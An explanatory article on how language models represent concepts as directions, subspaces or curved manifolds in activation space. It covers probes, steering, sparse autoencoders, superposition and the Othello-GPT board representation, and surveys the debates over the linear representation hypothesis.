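# Linear and curved representations in language models, and the search for hidden variables such as denoising progress

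## What are directions, subspaces and manifolds in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. To get from its input text to these probabilities, it computes long lists of numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how such models work inside, often treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and examine how the points are arranged. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) tabulates findings from this approach. In the small model GPT-2, the sentiment of film reviews varies along a straight direction. In Mistral 7B, the days of the week form a circle. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as straight directions, and circles are one reason people argue about it. Someone who knows where a concept is represented in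 this space can try to read it or change it while the model runs.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A large table assigns each token a list of numbers, called its starting vector. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from other tokens into each token's vector (only from earlier tokens, if the model generates text from left to right). The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately.

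The vector after a layer equals the vector before it plus an attention update and a feed-forward update (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*). This running vector is called the residual stream. At any point in the model, it is the starting vector plus all the updates added so far. After the last layer, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary by taking a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, with different weights for each token. It then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

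An activation is the residual stream's vector for one token at one layer. Papers also use "hidden state", "embedding" or "representation", mostly to mean the same thing. The open model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026, *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*). That comes to about 147,000 numbers for a single token.

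Reading an activation's numbers one at a time would be impractical, and for the residual stream it would probably also be the wrong approach. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using a network made of two linear steps. If you rotate the vectors that pass between the steps and build the reverse rotation into the second step, the output stays the same even though the individual numbers in between have changed. A transformer's layers read from and write to the residual stream largely through linear steps like these, so there is little reason to expect any single number in an activation to mean anything in particular. Researchers therefore look for directions at any angle to the axes.

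### Directions, with a worked example

In a toy model with three-dimensional activations, one activation might be h = (3, 1, 2), and the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) might track how positive a sentence is. Directions have length 1 by convention, and u does because 0.6² + 0.8² = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

The inner product of h and u, here the ordinary dot product, measures how much of u is in h. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 2.6, which is called the readout of h along u. Geometrically, projecting h at right angles onto the line through the origin along u gives a point 2.6 units from the origin.

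Adding 2u to h gives (4.2, 2.6, 2) and raises the readout along u by 2, to 4.6. The effect on the readout along any other direction depends on its angle to u. Two directions are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, when their inner product is zero. The direction (−0.8, 0.6, 0) is orthogonal to u, so its readout stays at −1.8. The first axis, (1, 0, 0), has an inner product of 0.6 with u, so its readout rises from 3 to 4.2. If that axis tracked formality, making the sentence more positive would also make it more formal.

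A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions, but far more that are nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in it typically have an inner product of around 1/64, which puts them within about a degree of a right angle. Superposition is the idea that models use nearly orthogonal directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions, with slight interference between them. Ferrando and colleagues report evidence for superposition from toy networks, where it appears when the features are rare in the training data.

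The dot product is only one of many possible inner products, and the choice affects which vectors count as orthogonal. *Mathematics for Machine Learning* (Deisenroth, Faisal and Ong, 2019) gives the example of (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which meet at 90 degrees under the dot product but at about 109.5 degrees under an inner product that gives the first coordinate twice the weight. Whether two concepts are orthogonal therefore depends on the inner product as well as on the concepts.

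### Flat shapes and curved ones

A subspace is the set of all points reachable from the origin by combining a few directions. One direction gives a line, and two give a plane. In the toy model, combining the first two axes gives all points of the form (a, b, 0), like the floor of a room. Projecting h onto this floor gives the nearest point on it, (3, 1, 0), which is straight below h. The readout along u is still 2.6 because u lies in the floor, but the projection removes whatever h represented along the third axis.

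A subspace shifted away from the origin is called an affine subspace. One example is a tabletop at height 2, made up of all points (a, b, 2), which contains h. Deisenroth and colleagues warn that machine-learning papers often say "linear" when they mean affine. This is usually harmless, but a layer's activations can share a large component unrelated to the concept under study, which puts the concept's plane far from the origin. Subtracting one activation from another removes this shared offset, just as the difference between any two points on the tabletop lies in the floor.

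A manifold is, roughly, a shape that may bend but looks like a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space when one zooms in far enough on any point. A circle and the surface of a ball are manifolds, but a figure of eight isn't, because it crosses itself. The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A circle and a coiled spring both have intrinsic dimension 1, although the circle needs a plane to lie in and the spring needs three dimensions.

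In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, a task that depends on the number of characters since the last line break. As that count goes from 1 to 150, the average activation moves along a twisting curve. The curve has intrinsic dimension 1 and lies almost entirely in a 6-dimensional subspace, which is a small part of the whole activation space. Much of the disagreement over "linear" representations comes from people talking about different objects, such as the bent curve or the flat subspace it lies in.

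Estimates for whole layers, with all concepts mixed together, are also low. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) puts the intrinsic dimension between 5 and 38 in models whose activations have 768 to 4,096 numbers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of about 19 to 22 for six models. The exact figures are not reliable, because estimates can change with the sample. Osman and colleagues first found that nouns occupy a higher-dimensional region of Qwen3-8B than prepositions do, but their sample had over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 distinct words of each kind and 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

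No one has shown that activations in general lie on a manifold in the mathematical sense. *Latent Semantic Manifolds* itself cites a finding that the starting vectors of tokens, before any layer has acted on them, violate this assumption. Papers in this literature mostly treat the manifold as a working hypothesis, and sometimes use the word just to describe a curve seen in a plot.

### The basic tools

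To locate "Monday" in a model's activation space, researchers usually average the activations over many uses of the word, because any single activation also carries information about the rest of the sentence. The result is called a mean activation vector, or centroid. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) explains the intuition that averaging suppresses what is peculiar to one example and preserves what the examples share. What they share also includes anything that merely tends to accompany Mondays. Subtracting the mean for "Monday" from the mean for "Friday" gives a vector that points from "Monday" to "Friday".

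Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. It also gives the share of the total variance that each direction accounts for. Gurnee and colleagues used PCA to find their 6-dimensional subspace. They computed 150 mean vectors, one per character count, and the first six components captured 95% of the variance. PCA can only find flat subspaces, so they saw the curve by plotting the means within the subspace.

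A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum plus a constant, so it amounts to a readout like the 2.6 above, except that the direction comes from labelled examples. A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network, can also pick up properties that no single weighted sum recovers. For numerical properties the usual score is R², the share of the variance in the true values that the predictions account for; 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. On the character count, a linear probe reached an R² of 0.985. That may look like proof of a straight line, and it isn't. Think of the spring again. Height alone tells you how far along the wire you are, however often the wire goes round. (Whether the model makes any use of what a probe can read is another matter.)

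Steering changes activations in the middle of a run to see how the output changes. The simplest version adds a multiple of a direction, as in the toy example. Ferrando and colleagues describe work in which subtracting enough of a sentiment direction made a model write text of the opposite sentiment. For a concept that lies on a curve, moving in a fixed direction soon leaves the curve, so it works better to subtract the mean vector for the current value and add the mean for the desired value. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long. Substituting the means for other character counts changed whether the model started a new line, even when they confined the swap to the 6-dimensional subspace.

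The methods so far work best when the researcher already has a property in mind, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. This network learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large collection, which usually has many more members than the activation has dimensions. Training penalises inaccurate reconstructions and heavy use of the collection, which pushes the network towards sums with few terms. Some of the learned directions are easy to recognise, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Lee and colleagues mention. Because the method assumes that activations are sums of directions, it breaks a curve into pieces. Using a close relative of the SAE, Gurnee and colleagues found ten directions along the character-count curve, each active over its own range of counts, such as about 35 to 55.

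### A variable nobody gave the model

A researcher studying how a model represents "Monday" can start from the word itself, which appears in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations represent the character count even though its input is a sequence of token numbers without their lengths. The model presumably computes the count because it makes line breaks much easier to predict. Quantities like this are hidden variables. They are useful for prediction, but the model has to infer them because the input doesn't give them separately.

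If researchers can find the geometry of known concepts, when is it reasonable to look for a variable that nobody gave the model? Diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked tokens over several steps, receive no separate signal for how much of the text is done, and Rulli and colleagues searched their activations for one. But activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, so a flexible enough probe may find such a variable even if the model doesn't use it.

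## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

Elhage and colleagues popularized the linear representation hypothesis in a 2022 paper, where they wrote that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. (Papers use "feature" and "concept" to mean much the same thing.) Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify a linear method such as a probe or an SAE.

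### Four claims under one name

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims and distinguishes four of them.

The oldest version of the claim is that changing a concept moves a vector in the same direction and by the same amount, whatever the starting point. In early word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector, going from "king" to "queen" takes roughly the same step as going from "man" to "woman". Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one benchmark but under 30% on a larger one.

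The decoding claim is that a linear probe can recover the concept from an activation. This can be true even when the displacement claim is false. On the coiled spring, for example, a linear probe can recover the height, but the step from one point to the next keeps changing direction.

The additive claim, which Yao and colleagues classify under superposition, is that an activation equals a constant vector plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The subspace claim is looser: a feature can occupy a flat region of any number of dimensions. The circle of weekdays has no single direction, but it lies in a plane, so it is consistent with the subspace claim.

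### Why a steering vector is not a probe

A steering vector and a probe's weights change differently when activations are rescaled, although both are lists of numbers of the same length and researchers often treat them as the same kind of thing. Suppose the activation is (3, 1), and (0.6, 0.8) serves both as a probe, with a readout of 2.6, and as a steering vector. If we double the first coordinate of every activation and halve the weights that the next step of the network applies to it, the network's output stays the same, but the activation becomes (6, 1). The probe then has to become (0.3, 0.8) to keep its readout of 2.6, while the steering vector has to become (1.2, 0.8) to keep its effect. The two vectors were identical before the rescaling and are about 36 degrees apart after it.

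If a matrix A transforms the activations, a steering vector v becomes Av, while probe weights w become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. These two rules are the same when A is a rotation but usually differ for other changes of coordinates. Yao and colleagues prove that no way of converting probes into steering vectors works under every change of coordinates, except the useless one that maps every probe to zero. A researcher has to choose an inner product to convert one into the other, and that choice is an extra assumption.

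None of the four claims involves angles or lengths, yet much of the evidence for them does. Cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1, changes when someone stretches a coordinate. So does the output of PCA, because stretching can change the direction along which the activations vary most. Subtracting one mean activation from another needs no inner product, but using the resulting vector may require one. Arditi and colleagues, for example, used such a difference to study whether a model refuses a request. In one experiment they added the vector to the model's activations, so its length mattered. In another they removed the activations' component along the vector, which depends only on the vector's direction. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues point out that they support different claims.

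Yao and colleagues accept that a training run produces one set of weights with a particular geometry, and that this geometry is a fact about the model. But to make a more general claim, a researcher has to show that the same geometry appears in other training runs, which few papers do.

### All features or some features

The claim that features are directions also doesn't specify whether it covers all features or only some. Lee and colleagues adopt Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong version, in which all features that a network uses are linear directions, and a weak version, in which some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, and the circular representation of weekdays is one of several. One good example makes the weak version true, and no counterexample can refute it, because it allows other features to be curved.

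Supporting examples don't establish a general result either. Two papers may both study "gender" even though one turns "king" into "queen" and the other looks at biased sentences about nurses. New models also keep replacing the ones researchers tested. Lee and colleagues conclude that whether the hypothesis is true isn't a well-defined question until someone specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset.

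One definition of linear representation fixes a model, a layer, a dataset and a feature, together with a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The feature assigns a correct value y(x) to each input x, and h(x) is the model's activation at that layer. The model represents the feature linearly at that layer if some matrix W and constant b make the average error of the prediction W·h(x) + b at most ε over the dataset. Meeting this definition does not show that the model uses the feature information in h(x), which requires an intervention to establish.

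Whether a feature counts as linear can depend on how it is worded. On a small model trained on games of Othello, linear probes for "black or white" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine or yours" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues' definition accounts for this by treating the two wordings as different features. It doesn't specify how much error to tolerate, so two researchers with the same probe could still disagree about whether a feature is linear.

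### Counterfactual pairs and the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to show how displacement, decoding and steering fit together. They start from the model's last step. Let λ be the final activation for some context, and let γ(y) be the unembedding vector of token y, meaning the weights that the model uses to score that token. The score is the inner product λ·γ(y), and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)). It follows that

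log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ·(γ("queen") − γ("king")).

Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can vary on its own, and they specify it with counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. The pairs for gender include "king" and "queen", and "man" and "woman". A concept has a linear representation among the unembedding vectors if the difference between the two vectors in every pair is a positive multiple of one vector, g. Substituting this difference into the equation gives log-odds of α(λ·g), where α is a positive number that may vary from pair to pair. So if all the pairs differ in the same direction, g is automatically a linear probe on contexts.

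The same equation describes steering. Adding a vector s to λ changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by s·(γ("queen") − γ("king")). A good steering vector for gender should make this change positive without affecting unrelated choices, such as "King" against "king". It therefore needs a positive inner product with g and a zero inner product with the corresponding vector for every concept that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues call such concepts causally separable. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be changed from English to both French and Russian at once.

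The probe g and the steering vector s are again different objects. At this layer, multiplying all unembedding vectors by any invertible matrix A and all final activations by A⁻ᵀ leaves every score unchanged. Training depends only on the resulting probabilities, so it can't single out one inner product as the right one. Park and colleagues instead require causally separable concepts to be orthogonal, and they call any inner product that meets this requirement a causal inner product. They prove that, given enough separable concepts, such an inner product converts each concept's g into its s.

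To compute an inner product, Park and colleagues assume that when you draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells you almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. In effect, the formula rescales the space so that these vectors vary equally in all directions, which is called whitening. The assumption leaves one number per dimension undetermined. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 and say that they have no principle for doing so.

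They tested the theory on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, including verb forms, country and capital, and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences between paired words lined up with the average difference for the other pairs far better than differences between random words did. A French-to-Spanish direction computed from single words also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the gender direction didn't. As they added more of the gender steering vector to the final activation for "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five.

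The method works only for concepts that have suitable word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example of a concept without such a pair, and adds that one pair can fit several concepts.

The bigger restriction is that the proofs cover only the last activation before scoring, because they depend on the formula for token scores. Park and colleagues say that they don't address intermediate layers, but Lee and colleagues note that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. A paper therefore can't use these theorems to justify a probe at an intermediate layer such as layer 15.

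### Concepts inside other concepts

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to features such as "is an animal", which have no natural opposite and so can't be studied with counterfactual pairs. It uses the whitened coordinates, where a probe and a steering vector for the same concept point the same way. Adding the "animal" vector must make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. A vector that changed those odds would represent some mixture of "animal" and "mammal".

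All animal words must therefore have exactly the same readout along the "animal" vector, because otherwise adding the vector would favour some animals over others. With a suitable origin, all other words have a readout of zero. Park and colleagues expect real models to satisfy these conditions only approximately. The shared readout also fixes the vector's length, which makes it meaningful to add and subtract concepts.

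In a two-dimensional toy version, "animal" could be (1, 0), "mammal" (1, 1) and "bird" (1, −1). The vector for "mammal" is not orthogonal to the one for "animal", since all mammals are animals. But "mammal" minus "animal", which is (0, 1), and "mammal" minus "bird", which is (0, 2), are both orthogonal to "animal". The theorem is that whenever the vectors exist, whatever distinguishes a subcategory is at right angles to the category that contains it. A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish then forms a solid shape with one alternative at each corner.

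To test this, Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They estimated a vector for each category in Gemma-2B, using some of the category's words. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the category and 0 for all other words. Member nouns that weren't used in the estimate scored near 1, and random words scored near 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which vector belonged to which word.

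In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) objects that this treats a category as just a list of its members. Xiong instead assigns directions to attributes, such as having feathers or laying eggs, and sets a threshold on each. A bird is anything that lies on the right side of every threshold, and a more specific category adds more thresholds. The attributes are still linear, but the category is a region with no single direction of its own.

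### Do random concepts look the same?

Golechha and Nandi (2024) objected in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* that much of this geometry appears whether or not the concepts make sense. A fuller version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024), describes two new datasets, one of emotions such as joy and sadness and another of five categories, each made up of roughly a hundred unrelated objects. Plots of both looked much like the ones for animals, and so did plots that used random, untrained unembedding vectors.

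This is partly because random directions in a space as large as Gemma-2B's, which has 2,048 dimensions, are nearly orthogonal anyway. Whitening also pushes the word vectors towards right angles. In the extreme case, with six tokens in six dimensions, it makes them all exactly orthogonal.

Suppose that has happened, and declare that tokens a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a alone is a "lant". Represent "blegg" by the average of its three tokens, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), and "lant" by (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their difference is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its inner product with "blegg" is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The theorem holds perfectly for categories that someone has just made up. (Golechha and colleagues write the sum of the tokens instead of the average, which gives −2. The average has the length that the theory requires.)

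Park conceded that the original experiments had too few controls and replied with new ones. When Park's team paired each category with a random parent category, the orthogonality vanished. Lee and colleagues show that this proves little, because if "mammal" and a random vector r are orthogonal, then r·("mammal" − r) equals minus the squared length of r, which can't be zero. In a second control, Park's team shuffled the word vectors but kept every subcategory inside its parent, and the orthogonality remained. This result supports the critics because it shows the "blegg" effect again.

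In the third and most informative control, Park's team estimated each category from a separate sample of words, so that a parent and its subcategory no longer shared training examples. The real vectors stayed orthogonal, but the shuffled ones did not. For "animal" to be orthogonal to "mammal" minus "animal", the "mammal" and "animal" vectors must have the same component along "animal". With separate samples, this can only happen if what makes the words in one sample animal-like carries over to the words in the other. So the result is real, but it is mainly about generalisation between words, and the orthogonality is a by-product.

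The dispute over emotions ended less clearly. Golechha and colleagues expected the vectors for joy and sadness to point in opposite directions but found them roughly unrelated. Park's team estimated both vectors, got a cosine similarity of 0.22, and argued that they needn't be opposed, since some contexts make both words more likely. For the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, chance alone would produce near-zero inner products between unrelated concepts, but it wouldn't produce the observed similarity among the verb concepts.

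*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the hierarchical pattern. Nava and Wyart observe that words close together in WordNet's tree tend to appear near each other in text. For simple word vectors that depend only on such co-occurrence statistics, they prove that the main axes of variation separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In their example, the second axis splits animals from plants, and the next two split birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found the same order in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. On this account, the hierarchy is real and the right angles are approximate, but the model needs no special mechanism for hierarchies to produce either.

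### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Three features in a plane are enough to show how superposition works and what its interference costs. Give them unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The inner product of any two of the three vectors is −0.5. When only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation is a₁ and the readouts along the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The true values are 1, 0 and 0, so the readout for each absent feature is off by 0.5. Setting negative readouts to zero, as many networks do inside their layers, removes both errors.

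When the first two features are active, the activation is a₁ + a₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Setting the negative readout to zero now leaves both active features at half their true strength. When all three are active, the three vectors sum to zero, so the activation is the same as when no features are active. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

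No choice of linear probes can remove the interference. The three vectors sum to zero, so any linear probe's readouts on them must also sum to zero. A probe with a readout of 1 on a₁ must therefore have a nonzero readout on at least one of the others. A nonlinear decoder can recover the correct strengths by subtracting the smallest of the three readouts from all of them and multiplying the results by 2/3. This turns (1, −0.5, −0.5) into (1, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, −1) into (1, 1, 0), which are exactly right. The method works whenever strengths are never negative and at most two features are active. It isn't linear, because which readout is smallest depends on the input.

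Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) study the general version of this difference in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They call features linearly represented when the activation is a sum of feature vectors, each weighted by its feature's strength, and linearly accessible when a linear probe can also recover each strength to within a small error ε. They then ask how many neurons (numbers in the activation) are enough for m features when at most k are active at a time.

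If the decoder may be nonlinear, the number of neurons needed is of order k log(m/k), by a classical result from signal processing. The decoder searches for the set of strengths with the smallest total size that could have produced the activation, and for a suitable choice of feature vectors it recovers them exactly. If the decoder must be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that about k² log m neurons suffice and that at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. For a million features (m) with at most 20 active at once (k), k log(m/k) is about 216 and k² log m is about 5,500. Both figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the requirements grow rather than real neuron counts. Doubling the number of features raises the linear figure by about 5%, while doubling the number active at once quadruples it.

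The k² arises because interference adds up. Each other active feature j adds an error to probe bᵢ equal to bᵢ·aⱼ times the feature's strength. With k features active, each unwanted inner product has to stay below about ε/k to keep the total error below ε. Random directions in d dimensions typically have inner products around 1/√d, so d must be at least of order k²/ε². The factor log m is there because the inner products must be small for many pairs of features at once. Garg and colleagues show that no other arrangement does much better by proving that, with too few neurons, some probe must pick up interference of the same sign from many features. Adding a constant and a simple nonlinearity to each probe doesn't help much either.

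Their results also show that features don't need orthogonal vectors to be read separately. Suppose that "cat" has the feature vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1), which is only 45 degrees away. The probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" still recover both strengths perfectly. To do this, each probe has to be orthogonal to the other feature's vector. In higher dimensions, Garg and colleagues construct cases where all the feature vectors point in nearly the same direction and each probe is nearly orthogonal to the feature it reads.

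Such arrangements need long vectors. If every feature vector and every probe has length close to 1 and the error is small, each probe must point almost the same way as its feature, and different features must be nearly orthogonal. In practice, SAEs often learn one vector to detect a feature and a different one to write it back into the activation. People have argued about which is the feature's true direction, but on Garg and colleagues' account a feature can have both.

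## Which concepts have been found along single directions?

The search for concept directions began with word embeddings, where the step from "king" to "queen" is the usual example. To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", a program takes the vector for "woman", subtracts "man", adds "king" and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe's score dropped from 75% to under 30% with the move to BATS, a larger set of such questions from 2016. Even so, the test is lenient because "queen" only has to be nearer than any other word, so pairs can pass even if their steps differ somewhat in length and direction.

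Language models still keep a table of token vectors, and researchers still find directions for concepts in it. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) drew directions between opposites such as "kind" and "cruel" and projected other words onto them. These projections correlated highly with people's ratings of the same words and, much like the ratings, reduced to about three dimensions. Each scale has a direction, but the directions overlap heavily, so a word's projection on one scale partly predicts its projection on others.

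### The Othello board

The best-studied case comes from the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer only on move lists from 20 million games played with random legal moves. The model had 8 layers, 512 numbers per activation and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move.

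The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

A model that predicts legal moves this well might be tracking the board, which is a hidden variable because the input contains only moves. Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, while that of probes with one hidden layer fell to 1.7%. They then adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output showed a board with one square changed. The model's predicted moves changed to match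 the altered board. For a while, these results looked like good evidence that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same model and changed the labels. Instead of "black" and "white" they used "mine" and "yours", meaning the colour of the player whose turn it is and the colour of the opponent. This is the change that took linear probes from 62–75% accuracy to 99%. With the new labels, accuracy was already 90.9% in the earliest layer they tested, and it peaked at 99.6%, slightly above the best nonlinear probe for black and white. (Li and colleagues' own linear probes had scored 77–80% with the old labels, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable, but the old labels do far worse on either count.)

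Some algebra shows why relabelling can make so much difference. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when m and t match, so its colour is the product m × t. Suppose the activation stores m and t along two separate directions. A linear probe for colour computes am + bt + c, which has to be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases, where m and t are both 1 or both −1, give a + b + c and −a − b + c. These add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The two white cases give a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. Since c can't be both, no linear probe gets all four cases right. A small nonlinear probe can, because |m + t| − 1 equals m × t in every case.

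Linear probes for the old labels, black and white, still partly worked because whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is. A probe that found every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on the 53% of squares that are empty and half of the remaining 47%, or about 76% in total. The black and white probes scored close to that.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses these directions. In 1,000 test positions, they picked a square and added the probe's direction for the desired state, such as "mine", to the residual stream at each layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. Changing a disc's colour this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 achieved with the gradient method, a much more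 powerful editing method. Erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Adding the direction worked only when they changed enough layers.

The direction for "empty" also helped show where the model computes which squares are empty. A linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones 76.8% of the time before the first layer's attention heads had run, and 98.9% of the time right after. This makes sense because a square stays occupied once someone has played there, so the attention heads only need to bring in the earlier moves.

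The board representation doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the model often had the correct legal moves before the layer where the probes first read the whole board correctly. Editing the representation late in the game still changed the predictions (errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11), so the model uses it then too. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model also has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are left.

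*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) separately compared the two sets of labels and also treated "mine" and "yours" as the more natural choice, since whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player moving and which to the opponent. Its linear probe worked even on a single-layer model.

A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the researcher tested for the wrong variable. But someone who may relabel variables freely can defend the linear hypothesis against almost any counterexample. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a model that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could describe the neuron as a nonlinear representation of distance or as a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. In Othello, the relabelling is convincing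 because researchers could also control the model's moves with the new directions, and because the rules treat the two colours symmetrically.

### Places, dates and truth

The evidence for similar findings in ordinary language models is usually less complete than it is for Othello-GPT, which is a toy model. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied the Llama-2 family using three sets of places (the world, the United States and New York City) and three sets of items with dates (historical figures, artworks and news headlines). They found linear representations of location for all three sets of places and of date for all three sets of dated items. These representations stayed stable when the prompt changed, and cities and natural landmarks shared the same representation of location.

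A place has two coordinates, so "linear" here means one direction for latitude and another for longitude, which together span a plane. (Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific, which a weighted sum can't reproduce, but few places lie near the jump.) Lee and colleagues reported that probe performance rose through the first half of the network and then levelled off. Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that reliably encode position or date. These results mainly show what someone can read from the model, so the evidence that the model uses the information is weaker than in the Othello work.

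Truth is harder to test because a true sentence and a false one can differ by a single word that is neither true nor false in itself. Marks and Tegmark compared activations for true and false factual statements. In large enough models, the two groups separated along a line when plotted, and probes trained on one set of statements also worked on others. Lee and colleagues cite this work for clear linear separation in intermediate layers. Marks and Tegmark then edited activations along the truth direction, which made a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

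Their simplest probe was the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones. It generalised as well as the alternatives, and the directions it found had more effect on the model's output. This fits the earlier distinction between probes and steering vectors. Training adjusts a probe's weights to avoid interference from other features, which can tilt them away from the direction in which activations move between false and true statements. The difference between the means gives that direction, at least if the true and false statements are otherwise alike. A single direction may not be enough, though, since Bürger and colleagues later located truth in a multidimensional subspace when they included negated statements.

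Researchers have also found directions for political perspective and safety. Kim, Evans and Schein, in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, probed the attention heads of three open models, including Llama 2, and found that activations for similar political views lie close together. According to Lee and colleagues, both the probes and the interventions worked best in the middle layers. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, looked for the layer where safe and unsafe concepts were furthest apart, then separated them along one direction in that layer. Choosing the layer this way is sensible for building a filter, but it means the result doesn't describe a typical layer.

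### When groups are merely separable

Many papers report only that two groups of activations are linearly separable, which is a weaker finding than a concept direction. It means that some linear readout puts one group above a threshold and the other below it, but the groups needn't otherwise be arranged along that readout in any orderly way.

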